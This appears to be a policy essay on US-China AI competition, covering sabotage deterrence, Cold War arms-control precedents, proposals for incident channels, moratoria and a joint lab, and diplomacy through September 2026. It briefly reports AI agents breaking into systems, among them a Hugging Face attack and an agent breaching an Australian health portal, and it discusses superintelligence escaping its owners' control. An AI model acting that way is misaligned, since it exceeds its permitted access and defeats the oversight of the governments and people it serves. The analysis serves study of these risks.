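A country could fail to adopt restraint that serves its interest, because the gains from racing are concentrated among far fewer people than the benefits of restraint. Suppose racing would earn one company $50 billion while imposing expected losses of $500 billion on the American public, or roughly $1,500 for each of about 330 million people. Most people would not campaign for a treaty over that amount, but the company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying and still keep nearly all of its gain.

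*When the chips are down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, treats technology companies as power brokers between Washington and Beijing. Rendall and colleagues cite the study and compare the industry's lobbying on the AI race with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and profited from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is plausible because AI companies know more about the most advanced models than almost any official does, which makes the companies' claims hard for officials to check.

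Companies can also use the race to argue for rules that would help them anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, for example, that OpenAI told the US government that restrictions on its use of copyrighted material would harm America's prospects against China. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, because this may frighten its rival into attacking. But he doubts that Washington could control the message, because companies and individuals have more influence over what people believe about AGI and strong reasons to promote it to investors.

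Armed services may also resist restraint, as the American Joint Chiefs of Staff did in the 1950s, according to Evangelista. Officers preparing for war with China will want any AI that China might have, and may lose funding and influence if politicians give up that AI. China's army presumably has similar reasons to resist. Chinese companies are less free than American ones to oppose their government, but they can still tell Communist Party officials what those officials want to hear about catching up with America.

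Commercial interests, however, do not always favour rivalry. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, and a company with customers in both countries has reason to want calm relations between them. Company heads and investors would suffer from losing control of AI like everybody else. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its competitors without doing much to reduce the danger.

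A trust dilemma like the one between rival states may explain why the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026. They may prefer a slower pace if their competitors accept it too, and a government rule could provide the assurance they lack. The calls are good evidence that the industry does not always want to go faster, but weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice to slow down. A company near the front could profit from a rule that held back those behind it, much as a leading state could profit from a halt. If a company delayed a valuable model at its own expense, that would be stronger evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices.

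Trump's response suggests that companies do not simply dictate policy either. He rejected the calls and repeated that America had to win. Industry leaders had earlier helped to make this case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both argued that democratic countries should develop AGI before authoritarian ones. Once a president has adopted such an argument and tied it to jobs and national pride, the people who first made it may be unable to change his mind.

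Employees who want a slower pace can also help expose violations of an agreement, because a large AI project needs many specialists and any of them might reveal one. This would probably expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating, because a Chinese engineer who informed foreigners about a state project would face much harsher punishment. Beijing might welcome this imbalance, but Washington would have to make up for it with other means of inspection.

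### Sabotage in place of agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could restrain rivals without an agreement. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, secretly if possible and by physical attack if necessary. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the system to obey its owner or escape control, because either outcome would threaten them. The expectation of sabotage should therefore deter any country from trying.

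The threat of sabotage works on a state that wants to win and does not fear losing control. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone was worth 12 and joint restraint 10. If sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a chance of sabotage above one in six would make restraint the better choice. This is coercion, but it could support cooperation based on self-interest by making an agreement less tempting to break.

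Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims, assuming the United States is in the lead. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would then take action that delayed American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the first claim at about 70 per cent and each of the others at about 60 per cent, given the claims before it. Multiplied together, these give the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of working. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan that needs several things to go right can be unlikely to work even when each is more likely than not.

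Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a false alarm could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

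Defenders reply that a state can deter without announcing exactly what would make it act. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO countries, who are more cautious than they would be if they knew that nobody would ever shoot at them. Defenders add that a state could begin with minor sabotage and leave time for talks before escalating. But the leading state could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a crisis, and a rival that waited for clear proof might act too late.

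Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because both sides could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first, but sabotage works only if a state strikes first. He would prefer the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up their own AI development and making their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, which would give both countries time to adjust. If it arrived suddenly, a promise not to attack would do little to reassure the side that was behind. His plan also lets both countries keep pursuing superintelligence, so it relies on safety work and resilience to deal with loss of control.

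Fear of sabotage could make loss of control more likely if it drove a state to hide its work and hurry to finish. Delaney notes that the United States might move AI development into hardened underground data centres or spread it across many sites. He also lists measures for those who want the threat of sabotage to remain effective, such as building data centres in remote places and not giving them the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also help foreign spies and criminals steal the models.

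Sabotage would not remove the need for inspections either. Delaney expects a lasting standoff to depend on verification, because each country would want to know whether the other had resumed work in secret. Sabotage could help punish a country that cheated, but each rival would still have to reveal enough to prove that it was not cheating.

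## Kinds of cooperation and their Cold War precedents

An agreement to exchange warnings requires much less trust than a moratorium, because a breach would harm the other side far less. The table lists the main proposals in order of how much trust they require.

| Proposal | What a state puts at risk | Nearest precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Embarrassment and a few secrets | Hotline (1963), Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) |
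| Sharing safety methods | Some help to the rival's AI programme | American disclosure of nuclear locks (early 1960s) |
| Agreed limits | Part of a lead | Test ban (1963), Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) |
| Moratorium | The chance of winning | Pause in nuclear tests (1958–61), Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Joint development | Separate control of the technology | Baruch Plan (1946) |

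### Warning of incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link that carried typed text rather than speech. They used it in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, during a war with Arab states. The White House told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose.

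Neither side had a reason to cheat on this arrangement. An American president who could explain an alarming move to Soviet leaders made an attack on his own country less likely, whatever he thought of them. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

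The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required a little more. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. There was no court and there were no penalties, but captains had reason to comply because neither navy gained much from a collision, and a captain who harassed a ship could expect the same in return. The agreement did not end all harassment. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. It also did not cover submerged submarines, for which secrecy mattered most.

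Warnings about AI, for example through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, would serve each government in the same way. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese ministry, a prompt American message might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. It would also help Chinese engineers shut the agents out before they spread further.

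After an accident, a government's main temptation is to keep quiet. In 1971 the superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. Yet when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, the Soviet Union and other states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An escaped AI would produce no fallout for other countries to detect, so a government could hope to hide it for longer.

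Governments would also have to agree on what to report. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules about who should receive which information. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and so miss anything that a company or government conceals.

A detailed report could also show a rival how capable the escaped system was. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. In such a race, each side would want to keep its exact position secret. A useful warning can leave out how capable the system was and explain only how to recognise and stop it.

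### Sharing safety methods

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. It also told the Soviet Union in outline how they worked. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so Washington gained from better Soviet locks even if Moscow gave nothing in return. Rendall and colleagues see the same incentive for rival states to share solutions to AI alignment.

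The disclosure needed no enforcement because Moscow had made no promise it could break. Bucknall and colleagues add that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details about the weapons. After 2001, by contrast, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but withheld its own lock designs, partly for fear of revealing too much about American warheads.

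Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research would meet this condition. For each of four areas, they consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than one's own state, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware, or a rival hides a flaw in the shared method |
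| Protocols | Common standards for reporting accidents | A state shapes the standards to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses the cluster to build more capable AI |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluation. Verification usually confirms a claim a developer has already made, so it need not produce new capabilities, and protocols mostly consist of what both sides know. Evaluation can be riskier because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" was a testing technique that also made models more useful.

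Verification also has an encouraging precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests but had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. They ratified it in 1990. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make it harder for either side to hide a back door.

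The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, not how much each area would reduce the danger from AI. The research that is safest to share may not be the most helpful. A common reporting standard would reveal almost nothing but would not stop a superintelligence from pursuing the wrong goals. A method that gave developers much better control over their systems might prevent a catastrophe but would also make those systems more useful to an army.

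Making a technology safer can even increase the danger, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions of it. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe show this effect, which they call risk compensation, with a formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Suppose a government can deploy a cautious AI system with a 5 per cent risk of disaster or a more powerful one with a 20 per cent risk. It will accept no more than 12 per cent, so it chooses the cautious system. Then its rival shares a method that halves both risks. The powerful system now carries a 10 per cent risk, so the government deploys it, and the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

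If the government had been using the powerful system all along, the same method would have cut the danger from 20 to 10 per cent. In the model, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of safety measures when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The objection therefore applies most to rivals who are still fairly careful. In an all-out race, where both already use the most dangerous systems they have, sharing safety methods is more likely to help. Sharing ways to detect danger may be safer than sharing ways to reduce it, because a test that exposes a hidden fault gives a careful government a reason to wait.

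### Agreed limits

A state can also share technology in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, since a country that broke it could lose the benefits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons similarly renounced them in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States might offer China advanced medical models in exchange for a limit on superintelligence research, but China would then have to accept second place in a technology that it considers vital.

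The superpowers accepted limits on their own weapons when both sides gave something up. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They gave up the largest test explosions and some research on how nuclear blasts affect missiles and radar. They could still test underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

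The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty covered only tests that each side could check for from outside the other's territory, using aircraft and ground stations that could pick up radioactive debris far from a test.

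The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 is a closer parallel to restraint on superintelligence, because a nearly perfect missile defence might have given one side a decisive advantage. Under the treaty, each superpower gave up a nationwide defence and so agreed to remain exposed to the other's missiles. Each could protect only two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area.

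Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other side's. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was complete, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Cheating was slow and visible, so the other side had time to respond. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted to build defences against smaller powers.

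When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, neither gave up a weapon that clearly worked. Defences were expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm them more cheaply by building more missiles. The United States completed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. By contrast, a state that agreed to limit AI would give up something that already earns money and improves every year.

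In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out the most detailed recent proposal for limits, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI so that each can take time over safety without fearing that the other is rushing ahead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think that people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

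Each government would gain time and keep most of the benefits of AI. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo says that economic output might double every year even during the slowdown. If that is right, governments would sacrifice less than it sounds. But AI that could double an economy every year would also be very powerful, so the limits would have to stop development quite close to the dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level is.

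Plan A would enforce compliance through measures such as data centres in third countries and switches that would let each side shut down the other's machines. These would reduce the benefit of cheating, since a state caught breaking the agreement could lose the computers it needed to win. They would also require far more trust in the equipment than the ABM Treaty did. A government would worry that its rival might use the switch in a war, or that hackers might use it.

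### A moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the moratorium held for almost three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and two months later exploded the largest bomb ever tested. It had evidently prepared while the moratorium was still in force. The United States was less prepared, but it could resume testing and catch up, because no series of tests would have let the Soviet Union dominate the world. In a race to superintelligence, a state might have no time to recover from a rival's surprise breakout.

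The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned a whole class of weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. They were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States therefore gained from a ban that discouraged other countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing, and it had little reason to cheat.

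The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention provided for no inspections that might have shown otherwise. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

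The programme also harmed Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and continued the work. This counts against the argument from self-interest, because the leaders kept a weapon that had escaped their control and killed their own people. But they may have judged dozens of deaths acceptable, and would presumably have thought differently about a danger to the whole country.

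Inspections can support a ban when both governments want one. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors stay permanently outside one of its missile factories. The Soviet government had refused such access for decades and accepted it only after Gorbachev came to power.

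The best-known call for an AI moratorium is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, described earlier. It is about a sentence long and doesn't explain how governments would enforce the prohibition it calls for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a much more detailed draft. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model and would track AI chips. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but people could keep using existing AI.

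The United States would give up its lead and China its chance of overtaking, but both would avoid the danger of a race. Whether they would comply without enforcement depends on whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Even in a trust dilemma, each would need confidence in the other, and the history of the biological weapons ban suggests that signing a treaty is not enough to create it. Compliance could be hard to verify, since a laboratory studying algorithms may be nearly as easy to hide as one studying anthrax.

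MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes a much shorter halt. Governments would agree in advance on a measurable threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress. When a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed the threshold, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and call an international convention. Delegates would discuss loss of control over AI and other problems, such as who may claim resources in space.

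If the United States led by six months, a one-month pause would shrink its lead by at most a sixth, a loss it could accept without trusting China. If it led by only three weeks, it would risk losing first place, and a president might look for reasons to deny that AI had crossed the threshold. A month is also very little time to negotiate a treaty. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty took two and a half years. The plan depends on governments doing much of the work beforehand, or on AI making the negotiations faster.

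### Joint development

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment for a violation.

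The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. It proposed the opposite order, with states banning and destroying the weapons before discussing controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

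The plan might have failed even with better sequencing. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and the proposed authority would have given foreigners, most from countries friendly to the United States, power over an important part of the Soviet economy. An American proposal to put superintelligence under international control could meet the same suspicion in Beijing, particularly if the United States kept its best systems until the end.

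In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose avoiding that problem by giving both countries the technology at the same time. They reject AI disarmament as a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up its civilian benefits, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals. But software is easier to share than missiles, since the leader can give its rival a copy and keep the original. If each country always had the other's best model, neither could gain a decisive advantage.

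A mere promise to share models would not be credible, since a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory more money and computing power than any other. The merged laboratory would adapt each model into separate American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because an excellent model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

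A joint laboratory would relieve each side's fear of defeat, which is the main motive for haste. Each side would also be training its rival's engineers and paying for its rival's AI. The laboratory would have to stay ahead of every other project, since otherwise a country could get a better model elsewhere and the old race would resume. It could therefore slow down for safety only if everyone else did too, or if it had a comfortable lead. A country could also use what it learned there in a secret project at home. Joint development would still depend on inspections or limits to give the engineers time.

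Rival states have worked together on expensive projects before. Bucknall and colleagues mention the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia run with other partners, and ITER, an international fusion project that is years behind schedule. The partners could not hope to gain military dominance from either project, so they had little reason to leave and finish the work alone.

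### What moved the superpowers to agree

In most of these agreements, both sides feared the same thing, but they also had other reasons to sign. Before the 1963 test ban, people in many countries had protested against fallout, which scientists were finding in milk and children's teeth. Both superpowers also hoped the ban would make it harder for other states to develop bombs. In 1972 both wanted to avoid the cost of missile defences that might not work. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so neither had to accept clear inferiority.

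The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that fear may not be enough without these other motives. In 1946 many scientists and politicians were terrified of atomic war, but only the United States had the bomb, and the two sides reached no agreement. By 1972 people were probably less frightened than during the Cuban missile crisis, yet the superpowers agreed to limit both missile defences and long-range missiles. Rough nuclear equality seems to have mattered a great deal, but this is only a plausible reading, because the cases are few and differ in many ways.

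The United States and China have no such settled equality in AI. Cost doesn't favour restraint either, because companies expect AI to bring in far more than they spend on it. Public pressure could help, as it did with fallout, but it would have to work on two very different governments. The Cold War record therefore supports modest AI agreements better than a moratorium, since the hotline and the disclosure of nuclear locks needed little besides fear of an accident.

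Several agreements followed shocks. The superpowers signed the hotline agreement and the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the convention on nuclear accidents came five months after Chernobyl. Plan A relies on the same pattern. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the American government turns to China after several "Mythos moments", alarming events named after an Anthropic AI model.

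But many crises, including the 1961 confrontation over Berlin, led to no cooperation. Leaders also have to survive a crisis to learn from it, as Kennedy and Khrushchev could because the Cuban missile crisis did not end in war. Governments that waited for an equally convincing scare about superintelligence might not get one until a system was already beyond their control. Accidents with weaker systems could serve as the warning instead, if leaders took them as a sign of worse to come and not just as faults to repair.

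Superintelligence also differs from nuclear weapons in that it could act against its owners. The superpowers mainly feared each other's weapons, and each could protect itself by threatening to retaliate. Threatening retaliation would not protect a government from its own misaligned superintelligence, so governments have a stronger selfish reason to be careful with superintelligence than they ever had with nuclear weapons. But during the Cold War, no two rivals gave up a powerful weapon mainly because they feared that the weapon itself would turn on them.

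The closest precedents are cases in which a state's own weapons programme endangered its people. The superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground when fallout alarmed the public, and fitted locks to their weapons when they worried about unauthorised launches. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons facility, the government lied about the cause. Each time, the government reduced or hid the hazard and kept the weapon. Leaders frightened by AI will probably respond the same way at first, asking their engineers for better controls while continuing the race.

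### Why the nuclear danger remains

Governments have recognised the danger of nuclear war for decades but have never removed it. The political scientist Matthew Rendall explains why in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), building on Nathan Sears's work on threats to humanity. He describes two obstacles in a summary of the article, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

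Timing affects whether rival states can cooperate. When nuclear weapons were new, leaders did not agree that they threatened everybody. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the weapons, which made them hard to give up. The political scientist Rabitz finds a similar pattern in the regulation of new technologies generally. Uncertainty prevents strong agreements at first, and although cooperation later becomes easier in principle, by then societies depend on the technology.

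The other obstacle is that it is easy to put off dealing with the risk of a rare catastrophe. Nuclear weapons probably make major wars less frequent but would make one far more destructive. Suppose deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. A president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8 per cent, while the risk over a century is about 63 per cent. Rendall thinks that keeping the weapons may be a reasonable gamble for each generation that considers only itself, even though it is a terrible one for all generations together. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war quite likely to kill them, yet few named it among their country's most important problems. They regarded it as a matter for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

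This seriously challenges the case for AI cooperation because it does not depend on leaders being foolish or badly informed. Rendall borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so anyone who discounts the future may always be tempted to climb one more.

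Governments could not remove the danger of nuclear weapons, but they did reduce it, mostly after the rivalry between the superpowers had eased. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

The risk from superintelligence may also be temporary, unlike the risk of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons exist. Some people expect the danger from AI to pass once researchers have solved alignment. If so, a temporary sacrifice would be enough, and leaders might accept that more readily than a permanent one. Rendall doubts that researchers will solve alignment once and for all, because it may take a long series of partial fixes, and a system that is safe at first may not stay safe.

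The timing is more favourable than it was for nuclear arms control after 1949, because a ban would require states to give up less now than after someone had built a superintelligence. But Rendall and Rabitz expect governments to disagree most about the danger at this stage, and companies are already investing heavily in the data centres that would make stopping harder.

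## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since late 2023. If the argument from self-interest is right, they should agree first on measures that require little trust, and go further as their leaders take the danger more seriously.

### From Bletchley Park to Lima

On 1 November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, by design or by accident, and that people might have trouble controlling them. They promised to cooperate on research but accepted no binding obligations, so signing required very little of either country.

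Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, these were the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, and Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency channel. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai also traces the official dialogue to this meeting.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits as a trap. The only participant the newspaper names was an American official, so the account may favour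 the American view.

The choice of delegates may partly explain what happened. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the talks, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. China used the dialogue largely to steady relations with Washington, as it had used climate talks. The American side was led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, which were more concerned with security and technology. Chinese diplomats who handle relations with the United States would naturally raise their main complaint about that country.

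In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, a government could still let AI identify incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. The Los Angeles Times describes a stronger promise, to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither leader gave up anything he was likely to want or gained a way to check on the other. Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal" and urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested.

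### Mythos and the return to talks

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed a model called Mythos and restricted access to it. People in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. After the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

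This is the best evidence in the diplomatic record that shared fear can produce cooperation. The administration had shown little interest in Sullivan's advice for more than a year, then reversed course within weeks of a frightening demonstration. But officials feared what people could do with Mythos at least as much as what it might do by itself.

Talks still had little support in Washington. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said at the time that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would soon lead the American side of the dialogue, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

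China's motives were also unclear. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up because they lacked computing power. A government that is behind might want talks because it fears the technology or because it hopes to slow the leader down. Many in Washington think China used its weaker position to win overly generous terms when it joined the World Trade Organization. Beijing could reply that if only American companies are racing to build AGI, it is up to the United States to stop them.

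### The September agreement

The two governments held the first session of the new dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue because they also lead the trade talks, China's Commerce Ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Economic officials therefore replaced the diplomats and security officials who led the Geneva talks.

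Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the passage on AI from each version.

| | White House | State Council |
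|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American name is misleading because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" so broadly that the dialogue could fulfil its stated purpose without ever discussing systems that greatly exceed human abilities. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the State Council kept the usual name.

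The two passages are nearly identical apart from the name. Neither mentions loss of control, limits AI development, or gives either side the right to inspect the other's work.

The agreement resembled Washington's position more than Beijing's. China had long called for broad rules under the United Nations, while the United States preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings. Asked whether the arrangement was closer to the American approach, a Chinese spokesman said China still wanted the UN to play the main role but was also willing to talk with Washington, according to Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

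China also accepted talks that left out its main complaint, chip export controls. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said the controls were not on the agenda. Earlier that month, three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models through distillation. Beijing took part anyway, which suggests that it valued the AI dialogue more than it had in Geneva. But it also had other reasons to keep talking, since the same negotiations produced a tariff deal covering $30 billion of goods and a two-month extension of the trade truce.

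### What would count as an incident

The governments announced the incident channel without publishing a threshold for using it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system. Huxiu says it is unsettled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and that Beijing wants equal treatment so that Washington cannot set the definition alone.

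Experts interviewed by VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

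If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and copied files without disrupting treatment, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. The case is realistic, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. A threshold based on access would give earlier warning than one based on harm, under which many warnings would come too late to prevent the damage. But it would also require governments to reveal more failures that had done little harm.

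Governments cannot report what companies hide from them, so Triolo thinks each country would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then assign technical staff to handle the warnings. He adds that the channel could be useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

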